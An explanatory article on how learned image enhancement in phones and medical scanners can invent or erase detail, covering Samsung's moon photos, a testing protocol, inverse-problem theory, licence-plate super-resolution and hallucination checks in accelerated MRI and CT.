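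When the user presses the shutter, Scene Optimiser checks again whether to enhance the detail. The phone takes more than ten pictures and merges them to reduce noise. Finally, a "detail enhancement engine", also based on deep learning, removes the remaining noise and enhances the details further.

Samsung therefore concedes that its phones recognise the moon and treat it differently from other subjects. But it told several news sites that the feature "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo". Both this statement and the Reddit user's results can be true, because a trained model can generate craters without pasting in a picture. Samsung does not say where the enhanced details come from when the frames contain none.

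In 2021, a Samsung spokesperson told Input that the phone did not apply texture effects, arguing that if it did, similar objects would get the same texture whenever the software confused them. That argument now looks weaker, because two years later the phone added lunar texture to a blurred picture that it identified as the moon, and to the grey square.

Samsung came closest to acknowledging the test in its closing promise to reduce confusion between "taking a picture of the real moon and an image of the moon". The promise concerns pictures of the moon shown on screens and does not commit the company to changing how its phones process the real moon.

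### A test protocol

These cases suggest a test that an investigator or a technically minded editor could run in an afternoon with a phone, a monitor and a second camera.

1. Use the same model as the device that made the disputed record, with the same software version if possible. Write down the version and every camera setting, and turn off automatic updates until the test is over.

2. Make several versions of one target and keep the files. One should be sharp. In another, shrink and blur the picture until the detail is beyond recovery, and clip the highlights. In a third, change a small feature so that it matches nothing in the training images, for example by moving a crater or adding a plain grey patch. For text, use random letters and digits, which a model cannot guess from the context. Masud and colleagues tested text separately from other pictures because invented text can so easily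 change what an image means.

3. Photograph the target with a second camera at close range, to record what the monitor or paper actually showed.

4. Change one condition at a time. Keep the phone in one place and step through the zoom levels, including some on both sides of any threshold the maker has published. Then change the distance at a fixed zoom, and the light after that. Light can matter even without a known trigger. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) describes a distant building whose windows had turned into shapes like Korean or Chinese characters, with fewer of them in a photo taken in brighter daylight.

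5. Repeat every shot with the feature on and off, and check that the switch did something, as Kriesel did with his file sizes. Set the exposure by hand if the phone allows it. On the S21 Ultra, turning off Scene Optimiser also left the moon an overexposed white ball, so a simple comparison would have mixed up two effects.

6. Take many shots under each condition. The WorkCentre 7556 gave a different answer on each run. If a device alters one shot in ten at random, a series of 30 will still come out clean about 4% of the time.

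7. Save everything, including raw files, any second version that the phone produces and a recording of the preview. A clean raw file beside an altered photo shows that the change came late in the processing.

*RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) uses a more exact form of this set-up. The researchers displayed high-quality photographs on a colour-calibrated monitor, photographed the screen with the test camera and used software to align the results with the originals. Photographing a real scene with a better camera would have required synchronised shots, and a long lens would have left parts of the reference out of focus. A monitor is also flat, which makes the alignment easier.

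The tester should decide what counts as an error before looking at the results. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts a new object, wrong text or a distorted face as a hallucination, but not blur alone. *VHA* (2026) also counts the loss or alteration of something visible in the original, and its human raters ignored differences in sharpness and noise. The *VHA* rule suits a reviewer better, because a vanished bag strap can matter as much as an invented one. Ideally the person who scores the pictures should not know which settings produced them.

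Average error over the whole picture is a poor score because, as *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) points out, a small false detail barely changes the average. Suppose a wrong digit covers 600 pixels of a 12-megapixel photo, and each of them is off by 100 brightness levels out of 255. The root mean squared error is 100 levels over the digit but only about 0.7 over the whole photo, which nobody would notice.

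### False positives and false negatives

A device can appear to invent detail when it has not. If the target was only mildly blurred, sharpening can recover some detail that the tester thought was gone. A monitor's pixel grid can produce stripes or ripples when a camera photographs it. Ordinary sharpening puts bright edges around dark shapes, and noise can look like texture. If the same patterns appear with the feature off, or in the second camera's picture, the model probably did not produce them. Detail that fits the subject but appears where the target was blank is much stronger evidence of invention.

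False negatives are probably more common. Most of the failed moon trials can be explained by the enhancement not triggering, and changing the target too much can also keep it from triggering. A moon with a new set of craters might go unrecognised, just as the far side does, so it is better to alter only one detail. The tester should also include a target known to trigger the enhancement. If that target comes out unenhanced too, the results for the other targets are inconclusive.

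Familiar subjects can also hide the effect, as in Input's comparison with the Sony camera. Some features exclude certain subjects by design. Google's generative zoom skips people, so a test with portraits could show no alteration even on a phone that rebuilds shop signs.

Software updates can make a test on a monitor less informative. If Samsung succeeds in distinguishing the real moon from a picture of it, the blurred-moon test will show no added detail even if the phone still adds detail to the real moon. A physical target avoids this problem. The tester can photograph a distant street sign at the same zoom and in the same light as the disputed picture, then walk up to the sign and read it.

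## Working out how much detail the measurement can support

If a disputed photograph shows a street sign, the reviewer may still be able to go and read the sign. But if it shows a passing car, the photograph may be the only evidence of the plate number. How much the reviewer can conclude then depends on how many different plate numbers could have produced the same sensor readings.

Working back from a measurement to a scene is called an inverse problem. Mathematicians write the measurement as y = f(x) + e, where x is the scene, f is everything the lens and sensor do to it, and e is noise. The device often cannot recover x from y with certainty, because f blurs fine details together and several scenes then fit the same measurement.

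A coarse sensor might record only the average of two pixels, one black (0) and one white (1). Its reading is 0.5 whether the scene is (0, 1) or (1, 0). One can measure the distance between two pictures by squaring the difference at each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. The two possible scenes are about 1.41 apart, so any single answer must be at least half that distance, about 0.71, from one of them. The grey picture (0.5, 0.5) is that far from both. A sharp picture, either (0, 1) or (1, 0), is perfect or 1.41 off, and one can't tell which from the reading.

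More computing power would not help. Another measurement would, such as a reading of the left pixel alone.

### Feasible sets and unavoidable false detail

Iagaru, Gottschling, Garnier and Hansen extend this reasoning to real images in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. Their feasible set contains every realistic scene that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise up to a chosen limit. The diameter of the set is the distance between the two members that differ most, which is 1.41 in the two-pixel example. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter that any possible measurement can have. ("Kernel" is the mathematical term for differences between scenes that leave no trace in the measurement.)

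An earlier theorem shows that no method can guarantee a worst-case error below half the worst-case kernel size. Iagaru and colleagues show that no false detail can be larger than the worst-case kernel size, under two assumptions. The method must be consistent, meaning that if its picture were the real scene, the sensor would have recorded the same measurement to within the noise. Its pictures must also be realistic, meaning that they belong to the set of scenes that can occur.

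The ceiling does not protect against every device. A phone that lays a full moon over an eclipsed sun produces a realistic picture that is inconsistent with the phone's readings, because a full moon would have produced different ones.

Another of their theorems shows that some false detail is unavoidable. If several scenes fit a measurement and a device returns one realistic picture consistent with it, that picture is one of the feasible scenes, and another feasible scene lies at least about half the diameter away. If that other scene was the real one, the picture contains a false detail or lacks a true one. The theorem also covers methods that return several similar pictures, and methods whose output hardly changes with noise in the measurement. Engineers sometimes add noise to the training data to make a network more stable, but according to Iagaru and colleagues this does not prevent false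 detail.

The theorem does not establish how often such errors occur, and the other scene may be very rare. It also does not apply to a device that breaks one of its assumptions. A device that produces the grey two-pixel picture breaks one because the picture is not a realistic scene. Showing the user both (0, 1) and (1, 0) would also break one, but few people would want such a camera.

An impressive reconstruction can therefore be a warning sign. If a network perfectly reproduces a detail that the measurement barely registered, it will tend to produce the same detail when that detail is absent. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem to training. Engineers reward a network for matching every training picture, including pictures whose measurements are almost identical. To tell those pictures apart, the network has to react strongly to tiny differences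 in the measurement, so a little noise can switch its output from one picture to another. The paper shows that in some cases a network can beat older methods only by becoming unstable, and that the larger its advantage, the more unstable it is.

### Estimating the ambiguity without the true scene

A reviewer rarely has the true scene to compare with, so Iagaru and colleagues propose estimating a feasible set from a large collection of example scenes. Software calculates the measurement each example would have produced, keeps the examples that match the actual measurement to within the noise, and finds the two that differ most. A person then compares the two. If one shows a B and the other an 8, the measurement is not enough to determine which character was there, regardless of which one appears in the phone's image.

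As the collection grows, the estimated diameter approaches the true one from below, provided the examples cover every kind of scene that can occur. Finding two rival scenes is therefore good evidence that the measurement is ambiguous, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is unambiguous, because the collection may lack the right example.

They also describe a manual test for a single detail. A radiologist who wonders whether a reconstruction has missed a cyst can take a cyst from another scan, remove the part that the measurement would have registered, paste the rest into the reconstruction and blend the edges. If the result still looks like a realistic scan with a cyst, the measurement cannot show whether the patient has one. If removing that part has ruined the cyst, a real one would have shown up in the measurement, and a reconstruction consistent with the measurement can be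 trusted on that point.

This test requires f to be known and linear. Linear means that measuring two scenes added together gives the sum of their separate measurements. An outsider would struggle to meet that requirement for a phone. But an investigator with the least processed version of a photograph could try a rougher test on a number plate. They could shrink a clean B and a clean 8 to the size they would have in the file, blur them, and check whether they still differ by more than the noise.

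### Experiments on digits, brain scans and satellite images

Iagaru and colleagues first tested their theory on handwritten digits, reduced from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. They trained the same type of enlarging network three times, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The most similar low-resolution digits were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so the noise was large enough that some could be mistaken for each other. The researchers also left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data, to see how the networks would handle realistic scenes they had not been trained on.

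They then inspected 100 test images by eye. The network trained without noise reconstructed them almost perfectly and without adding false content, even for the missing digits. This fits the theory, because no two digits in the collection had identical low-resolution versions, so the worst-case kernel size was zero. Some false reconstructions appeared at a noise level of 0.3, and they were more frequent and worse at 0.6.

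For two of the wrong digits, the researchers also ran the network on 50 noisy variants of the low-resolution picture. Every result was closer to the wrong digit than to the right one, so running the software again would not have exposed the mistake.

The next experiment simulated an MRI scanner working eight times faster than normal by taking fewer readings. The researchers had more than 16,500 brain images, but no two gave measurements similar enough for the automatic search to work, so they pasted in details by hand. When they added a cyst or removed blood vessels, the reconstruction hardly changed. If the scan with the cyst had come from a real patient, the software would have left the cyst out. A mass from another scan did leave a clear trace in the measurement, so a consistent method could not have invented it.

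To measure this, they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity in the brain, in 2,000 scans. They kept 1,686 pairs after discarding some, including those whose measurements differed too much. In theory, the larger of the two errors in each pair must be at least half the distance between the two scans. It was usually higher than this minimum but of the same order of magnitude, so the theory gives a rough idea of how large an error to expect. Outside simulations, radiologists have also found false marks in accelerated clinical scans.

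The third experiment used images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, whose sharpest pixels cover squares 10 metres across. A diffusion model enlarged the images to 2.5-metre pixels, so it had to supply 16 values for each one measured. With only 179 pairs of images, the researchers could not expect to find two whole scenes that matched, so they cut the images into more than 160,000 small patches and searched those for matches.

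The measurement was also consistent with farmland on one patch in the middle of a forest, although farmland there is unlikely. The manual test showed that the measurement could not establish whether certain buildings were in good condition. But the measurement could rule out the disappearance of a group of houses, because removing them would have changed the readings too much.

In this experiment, the model's errors fell to the theoretical minimum. According to the researchers, this suggests that the model predicted something near the middle of the feasible set and avoided sharp detail, much like the grey picture in the two-pixel example.

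All these results depend on how one measures distance. The researchers compared only the region around the detail in question, and an expert still has to decide which differences matter.

### The price of a realistic picture

In the two-pixel example, realism also doubles the average squared error. The grey picture has an error of 0.5 every time. If both scenes are equally common, a sharp guess has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1.0. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than double the error. A method can achieve it within that limit by drawing at random from the scenes that fit the measurement, choosing each in proportion to its probability.

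*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula for the stages in between, which Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021:

D = D* + (P* − P)²

Here P measures how far the method's pictures, taken as a group, are from genuine ones, and D is the smallest average squared error possible at that level of realism. D* and P* are the values for the blurred picture with the lowest error. Mild sharpening adds little error, and the last steps towards a completely convincing picture add the most. In the two-pixel example, D* is 0.5 and P* is 0.71. Suppose the device goes halfway towards a sharp picture and returns (0.25, 0.75) or (0.75, 0.25). This halves P but raises the average squared error only to 0.625. Going the rest of the way adds another 0.375.

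Blau and Michaeli also proved that the trade-off holds for any measure of error, so engineers cannot avoid it by choosing a different one. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues extend the analysis to hallucination. They start from a problem's inherent uncertainty, which is a measure of how widely the possible scenes still vary once the measurement is known. If a method's pictures are perfectly realistic, the uncertainty of its errors must be at least twice the inherent uncertainty. This applies to every kind of model, and uncertainty rises faster with realism when a picture has more pixels. But the theorem concerns the statistical spread of errors, so it can't be used to predict how many letters a phone will get wrong.

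Legibility competes with both accuracy and realism. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved that a restoration method cannot simultaneously minimise average error, lack of realism and the error rate of a program that classifies the result. A zoom model tuned to look good may therefore make an 8 harder to tell from a B. In tests on medical images, *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) found that reconstructions could contain imperceptible hallucinations even when they scored very well on realism and on fidelity to the data.

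### How much a crisp letter proves

Suppose that a phone's image shows a B 90% of the time when the character on a licence plate is a B, and 80% of the time when it is an 8. These figures are invented to show how to turn a phone's error rates into evidential weight. Dividing 90 by 80 gives the likelihood ratio, 1.125, which measures how strongly a B in the image favours a real B over an 8. The reviewer takes the odds of a B against an 8 from all the other evidence and multiplies them by this ratio. If those odds were even, they become 1.125 to 1, a 53% probability that the character is a B, however crisp it looks in the image.

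If the phone prints an 8 in all the remaining cases, a printed 8 would be better evidence than a printed B. It would appear for 20% of real 8s and 10% of real Bs, a likelihood ratio of 2, which turns even odds into a probability of 67%. Knowing that the phone gets 90% of Bs right is therefore of little use unless the reviewer also knows how often it prints a B for something else.

A tester can estimate both rates by photographing known plates, but this takes many photographs. If the phone printed a B in 90 out of 100 photographs of a B and 80 out of 100 photographs of an 8, the 95% range for the likelihood ratio would still run from about 1.0 to 1.27.

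The reviewer cannot simply multiply the ratios from two photographs of the same plate. Multiplying them is valid only if the errors are independent, and the same model working on almost the same blur will probably make the same mistake twice.

The sensor readings limit how much software can recover about the plate. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the finished picture depends on the plate only through the readings, it cannot contain more information about the plate than the readings do. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) set out and test this theorem in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* They also prove that, for a choice between two answers, an ideal reader who knew all the relevant probabilities would do at least as well with the original readings as with any processed version.

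Merging several frames does not break this rule, because the extra frames are extra readings. A phone could also gain information by looking up a shop sign in an online map, but the lettering would then be evidence of what was on the map. Training on millions of photographs of other cars can teach a model what plates usually look like, but those photographs contain no information about the plate in this photograph.

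### When a good prior helps

Real readers are not ideal, and enhancement often helps them. Turgeman and Tirer studied why, using a simple classifier that approaches the ideal reader as its training set grows. They proved that with any finite, balanced training set, a suitable processing step lowers the classifier's error rate. In one simulation with 10,000 training examples, the processing removed about 6% of the errors. They saw the same pattern when one neural network cleaned up noisy photographs before another sorted them into ten classes. The benefit shrank as the training set became very large.

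Enhancement can make distant number plates much easier for software to read. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (Nascimento, Lima and colleagues, 2025) uses images of vehicles that a roadside camera in Brazil recorded both far away and close up. A text-recognition program read the whole plate correctly in 2.2% of the distant images before enhancement and 29.9% after enhancement by the best models, compared with 85.2% of the close-up images. Enhancement raised the share of distant images with at least five of the seven characters read correctly from 20.1% to as much as 77.1%.

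A number plate reading with at most two wrong characters is very useful for a search. The older Brazilian format, three letters followed by four digits, allows about 176 million plates, and only 5,173 of them differ from a given reading in at most two places. Police could then check which of those belong to cars of the right make and colour. But about seven in ten of the complete readings were wrong, and a wrong reading may well match somebody else's plate.

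Higher resolution improved the results more than a better model did. When the researchers combined the readings from five images of each vehicle, the five models they tested got between 28.3% and 42.3% of the plates entirely right. The best model got 23.5% right on the lower-resolution video and 61.4% on the higher-resolution video. A typical distant plate was 35 pixels wide in the lower-resolution video, or at most about five pixels per character, and 49 pixels wide in the higher-resolution video, or at most about seven.

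A well-trained text-recognition model may not need an enhanced picture. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 99 teams submitted readings of distant plates, using five images of each. The winners trained an enhancement model together with a text-recognition model and read 82.13% of the plates correctly. The third-placed team gave the low-resolution images to text-recognition models without a separate enhancement step and got 80.17%. This is roughly what one would expect from the data-processing inequality when the text-recognition model has had plenty of suitable training.

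Even the winning system misread 17.87% of the plates, and its confidence scores gave little indication of which ones. On average, they were only 6.67 percentage points higher for correct readings than for wrong ones. The 17th-place system read fewer plates correctly (77.30%), but its confidence gap was 22.80 points. An investigator who has to decide which readings to follow up might be better off with that system.

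### When a good prior misleads

A prior can mislead a reviewer who does not realise that it has already shaped the picture. Suppose that four out of five cars that could have been at the scene have a B in the disputed position, and that the phone's model has learned the same pattern from its training data. If the blur contains no information about the character, the model may print a B every time. It will be right in 80% of cases, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of a B should stay at 80%. A reviewer who treated the photograph as independent evidence with 80% accuracy would count the same background knowledge twice, multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1 and arriving at 94%.

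The danger is greatest with rare events, which are often why someone is examining the recording. Blau and Michaeli consider a method that makes the fewest mistakes possible by always returning the most probable answer. In their example with the values −1, 0 and 1, suppose that 0 occurs 20% of the time and each of the others 40%. With the noise they assume, the method never returns 0, whatever the reading.

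Something similar happened with noisy pictures of handwritten digits, about one in eleven of which were blank. As the noise increased, the most-probable-answer method returned more and more blanks, erasing digits that were there. The likely reason is that all blank pictures are identical, while every handwritten digit is slightly different, so a blank is more probable than any particular picture of a digit.

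A detail that is missing from the training data can disappear in the same way. Gottschling and colleagues describe a network trained to reconstruct images of ellipses. When they added a picture of a bird and a logo to one of the images, the network removed the addition and distorted even the ellipse above it.

High average accuracy can hide such failures. Suppose one scan in 1,000 contains a small lesion that leaves no usable trace in the measurement, and the software always leaves it out. The software is then right about 99.9% of the scans. But it produces the same clean picture whether or not the lesion is there, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and after a clean picture the patient's chance of having the lesion is still one in 1,000.

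## Checking reconstructed medical scans against a reference

A reconstructed scan may contain no sign that a lesion is missing, but radiologists can look for such errors by checking a quick scan against a more thorough one of the same patient. The thorough scan is a reference recording, meaning a fuller measurement of the same scene. Phone owners rarely have such a reference, so some of the best measurements of what learned reconstruction gets right and wrong come from medicine.

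### Why scanners take fewer measurements

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions, and an MRI scanner records the strength and position of each pattern. A calculation called the Fourier transform then adds them up to produce the image. Wide stripes supply the broad shapes and narrow ones the fine detail. The scanner collects this data line by line, so skipping some lines, known as undersampling, shortens the scan. Patients then have less time to move and blur the image, and the hospital can examine more of them.

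CT scanners send X-rays through the body from many angles. Using fewer angles or a weaker beam exposes the patient to less radiation, but leaves gaps or noise in the data.

Software filled such gaps long before it used neural networks. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* (2025) describes the two main methods in MRI. Parallel imaging combines the signals from several receiver coils, and compressed sensing relies on the fact that a scan can be described with far fewer numbers than it has pixels. A learned reconstruction usually builds on these methods with a network trained on complete scans. Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve Boost*, for example, turns raw data into a finished image and offers three strengths of noise removal.

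Acceleration also makes the network's input noisier. In its advice to users, Siemens Healthineers estimates that raising the acceleration factor from 1 to 4 halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

AI tools can shorten MRI scans, but the time saved varies. *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) cites a study of 7,346 examinations on ten scanners. One tool cut scanning time by up to 53% and the time patients spent in the room by up to 41%. Another cut scanning time by up to 27% but hardly changed the time in the room, because staff still had to position each patient and prepare the scan.

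Researchers noticed early on that networks could fill gaps in scan data with the wrong content. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, contestants received undersampled data from real scanners and tried to reproduce the images that complete scans had produced. Some entries contained false brain structures. According to *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, hallucinations appeared even among the highest-ranked entries.

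### Deep Resolve Boost in brain and hip scans

*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) compared Deep Resolve Boost with standard brain imaging. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* quotes its main results. The accelerated images were of good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences matched or exceeded the standard scan in quality. (A sequence is a series of images made with particular scanner settings, and an examination usually includes several.) However, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.

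If the quality and new-artifact figures cover the same sequences, at least 80% of those sequences had a new artifact even though their overall quality was no worse. An overall rating can evidently miss local errors. The new artifacts commonly affected the brainstem and deep grey matter, and the accelerated images showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly.

Hakim and colleagues' figure of 84.8% counts sequences with new artifacts of any kind, not just false lesions. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, distinguish hallucinations from conventional artifacts such as streaks, which a radiologist can recognise. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many patients would have received a wrong diagnosis.

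Some of the artifacts could have misled a radiologist, though. In two patients, the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but contained new signals in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, confirmed that those areas had no lesions.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar error in a scan of a 30-year-old man's hip. A conventional scan took 3 minutes 3 seconds and showed an intact joint. The scan with Deep Resolve Boost took a minute less but showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect. The false damage appeared in at least eleven consecutive images.

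The case does not isolate the effect of the software, because the fast scan skipped more lines and also aimed for much finer resolution, with each measured point covering less than a quarter of the area. The network therefore had to compensate for much more than a minute less of scanning. Bosbach and colleagues also treated the conventional scan as correct, although a coarser scan can miss fine damage and the man did have hip pain. But if the damage was real, the conventional scan would have had to miss it even though it was visible across eleven images.

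### Reader studies with favourable results

Many comparisons have had good results. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) compared conventional scans of 26 patients with scans of the same patients made using Siemens' Deep Resolve software. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences without knowing which was which, and the faster Deep Resolve scans kept their quality. But even if none of the 26 patients had a false lesion, the true rate could be as high as 11% of patients at 95% confidence.

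*Application of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Combined Super-Resolution and Partial Fourier Reconstruction* (2022) comes closer to testing diagnosis. Two readers examined 40 abdominal and pelvic scans, and both found the same number of lesions. The median lesion measured 11 millimetres on the standard images and 12 on the enhanced ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the enhanced scans were only about one second shorter than the 16-second standard scans, so this is weak evidence about scans that take half as long.

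In *Deep learning-based acceleration and denoising of 0.55T MRI* (2025), readers also found that a network reduced artifacts. This is compatible with the results of Hakim and colleagues, because a network can remove visible noise while adding something that looks like anatomy. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (2026), Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues had three readers rate 150 knee examinations for overall quality, clarity of the anatomy and several kinds of flaw. Such ratings help judge whether an image is readable, but a reader would need another scan of the same knee to detect a false tear added by the network.

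Haller and colleagues asked vendors of commercial tools for published research and collected 93 studies covering about 12,000 patients. Vendors have little reason to volunteer an unfavourable study. Nearly all the studies (94%) assessed how good the images looked, but only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. That share was 22% for tools from scanner manufacturers and 82% for independent tools, although only 11 studies covered independent tools.

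One would expect problems with small lesions. In one study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, the accelerated scans had a sensitivity of 92%, and faint lesions under 4 millimetres were more likely to be missed. The protocol was unusual, so a better one might have detected more. Haller and colleagues also show a patient whose probable tiny metastases were visible on a standard scan, disappeared on a follow-up scan with a commercial acceleration tool, and reappeared on the next standard scan. A doctor who saw only the first two scans might have concluded that the treatment was working.

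Even an image with no visible error can distort a measurement. In patients with multiple sclerosis, total brain volume measured 0.9% lower on accelerated scans than on standard scans, while the volume of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, measured 4% higher. Healthy people in the comparison groups lose about 1% of their brain volume a year, and people with Alzheimer's disease about 3%. Switching from standard to accelerated scans between visits could therefore look like nearly a year of healthy brain shrinkage.

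Haller and colleagues still think hallucinations are probably rare at the two- to fourfold acceleration in common use. In one set of examples they reproduce, disease largely disappeared from the images only above 24-fold acceleration. But they acknowledge that few studies have investigated hallucinations. Their conclusion that none have been reported with commercial tools under recommended protocols also depends on which protocols count as recommended. The hip scan used a commercial tool at threefold acceleration, though at very fine resolution.

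### Comparing small patches with a reference

Reading every pair of scans side by side is slow, and a false detail may occupy only a tiny part of the image. Four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) propose an automatic comparison, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, published in March 2026.

1. The tester makes a reference image from complete data with a conventional method, and a second image of the same anatomy with the method under test.

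2. Software cuts both images into matching patches. The researchers used patches of 64 by 64 pixels for the CT enlargement test and 48 by 48 for MRI. In larger patches, correctly restored anatomy can drown out a small error, while very small ones cause more false alarms.

3. The software splits each patch into striped patterns with a Fourier transform and groups patterns of similar width into a "ring". For each ring it calculates how well the two patches agree:

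FRC = Σ(A × B*) / √(Σ|A|² × Σ|B|²)

A and B are the Fourier values of the reference patch and the tested patch. They are complex numbers, which record the strength and position of each pattern, and B* is the complex conjugate of B. If a ring had only two values, 3 and 4 in the reference patch and 4 and 3 in the tested patch, the result would be 24/25, or 0.96. If the tested values were 4 and −3, the result would be 0.

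4. Moving from wide stripes to narrow ones, the software finds the point where agreement drops below a set level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI. Some disagreement in the finest patterns is normal, because they consist largely of noise.

5. If agreement drops too early, the software flags the patch as a possible hallucination. To decide what counts as too early, the researchers run the same comparison on known hallucinations and set the cut-off just above the highest crossing point among them:

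cut-off = max(x₁, x₂, ..., xₖ) + ε

Here each x is the crossing point for one known hallucination, and ε is a very small number. For CT enlargement, this gave 0.35, which the researchers relaxed to 0.33. On their scale, 0.33 corresponds to stripes that repeat about every 3 millimetres.

The researchers tried the method on three tasks. In the first, networks enlarged CT images fourfold. In the second, several methods reconstructed children's brain images from a third of the usual MRI data. One of these was a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, trained on adult scans. In the third, a more advanced network reconstructed CT images from only 36 viewing angles.

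The table gives the measured rates for the first two tasks, alongside two conventional scores for which higher values are better. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from the average squared error, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

| Task and method | Patches flagged | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT enlargement, smooth images: simple interpolation | 36.8% | 33.85 | 0.904 |
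| Same images: SRGAN network | 3.7% | 36.74 | 0.945 |
| Same images: SR-WGAN network | 4.2% | 39.93 | 0.970 |
| CT enlargement, sharp images: simple interpolation | 39.0% | 32.86 | 0.818 |
| Same images: SRGAN network | 6.5% | 33.72 | 0.860 |
| Same images: SR-WGAN network | 7.5% | 36.05 | 0.878 |
| MRI, nearly all data: Fourier transform | 1.0% | 30.54 | 0.96 |
| MRI, half the data: Fourier transform | 11.2% | 29.23 | 0.95 |
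| MRI, a third of the data: Fourier transform | 30.6% | 27.67 | 0.92 |
| MRI, a third of the data: U-Net | 21.9% | 28.18 | 0.93 |
| MRI, a third of the data: total variation | 21.4% | 28.13 | 0.93 |

The U-Net did better than a plain Fourier transform of the same data, but its images had about twice as many flagged patches as those from a plain transform of half the data from a full scan. It therefore recovered only part of what a longer scan would have measured. Total variation, an older method that needs no training and favours smooth areas with clear edges, did about as well as the U-Net.

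The reconstructions look better on the two conventional scores than on the count of flagged patches. SR-WGAN beat SRGAN on both scores but had more flagged patches. The U-Net had about 20 times as many flagged patches as the nearly complete scan, but its PSNR was only about 2.4 decibels lower. A missing fold of the brain hardly changes either score, just as a wrong digit hardly changes the scores of a large photo.

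Some of the CT errors could be serious. One network produced an image with two loops of bowel where there was only one. In another image, fat looked like air, which radiologists check for because even small amounts in an unexpected place can be a warning sign.

In the third task, the software flagged nothing at a lenient cut-off. With a stricter cut-off and smaller patches, it flagged several areas, and a medical officer confirmed errors such as a smoothed bowel wall and false dark bands. The paper gives no rate for this task.

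A flagged patch is not necessarily a hallucination, because the method also flags missing detail. It flagged more than a third of the patches in images made by simple interpolation, which only blurs them. It also missed some false details in one CT slice and caught them only in the next. Because the formula divides out the overall strength of each ring, it may miss a lesion that keeps its shape but becomes fainter.

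The samples were small. The CT images all came from one patient, as did the five images used to set the cut-off, and the MRI test covered four images. The medical officer found some anomaly in nearly all the flagged MRI patches, but nobody has yet measured how often the method misses clinically important errors. The method's percentages are therefore better for comparing methods on the same scans than for estimating the risk to a patient.

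### Provoking a false structure with a tiny change

Another way to test a network is to search for inputs that make it fail. In February 2026, Buğday, Saeys and Peck did this with two public networks, a U-Net and a VarNet, using knee and brain scans from the fastMRI collection (*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*).

The researchers first had the network reconstruct a scan, then drew a short white line in the middle of it. They used software to look for a tiny change to the raw data that would make the network produce the line. Through 150 rounds of adjustment, the software tried to minimise the sum of two errors: the difference from the marked image inside the area of the line, and the difference from the original reconstruction everywhere else. It could not change any value in the raw data by more than 0.000001 in the data's own units.

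The change was practically invisible in images made directly from the data, without a network. The average SSIM between the original and altered versions rounded to 1.00. After reconstruction by a network, the average ranged from 0.98 for the VarNet's brain scans to 0.68 for the U-Net's. A short line should barely affect the score for a whole image, so the attack on the U-Net probably distorted much more than the intended area.

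Buğday and colleagues then tried to use PSNR, SSIM and another measure of average error, normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE), to separate reliable reconstructions from hallucinated ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely. This agrees with the FDA researchers' results, which involved no deliberate attack. A developer who reports only these scores has not shown that the images are free of false detail.

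The experiment is weaker evidence about everyday scanning. Buğday and colleagues argue that ordinary noise could easily cause hallucinations, but they tested a change designed to cause them. Haller and colleagues consider such a pattern extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Earlier studies also disagree about whether networks are more fragile than older methods. The experiment shows that these networks can turn a nearly invisible difference in the data into a visible structure, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in patients' scans.

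### Choosing a reference

A hospital needs to compare reconstructed scans with reference scans before it adopts a reconstruction tool, and again when it changes the acceleration or the strength of noise removal. It should also repeat the comparison before using the tool on a new group of patients, such as children if the training data came from adults.

Ideally, the reference is a scan without learned reconstruction, made in the same session and with as little acceleration as the patient can tolerate. The two scans should match in resolution, contrast and position. Otherwise, the tester may mistake an effect of the scanner settings for an error by the network. Haller and colleagues describe an accelerated scan of the lower spine that seemed to show a possible tumour, while a standard scan several days later was normal. The shortened sequence, rather than an error by the network, may have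 changed the signal from the spinal fluid.

Some scanners can help to show whether an error came from the reconstruction network or from the fast scan itself. Siemens Healthineers offers a preview option that makes a conventional reconstruction before the Deep Resolve Boost reconstruction. If a suspicious feature appears only in the Deep Resolve Boost image, the network probably added or exaggerated it. But the preview cannot replace a fuller scan, because a lesion that the fast scan missed may be absent from both images.

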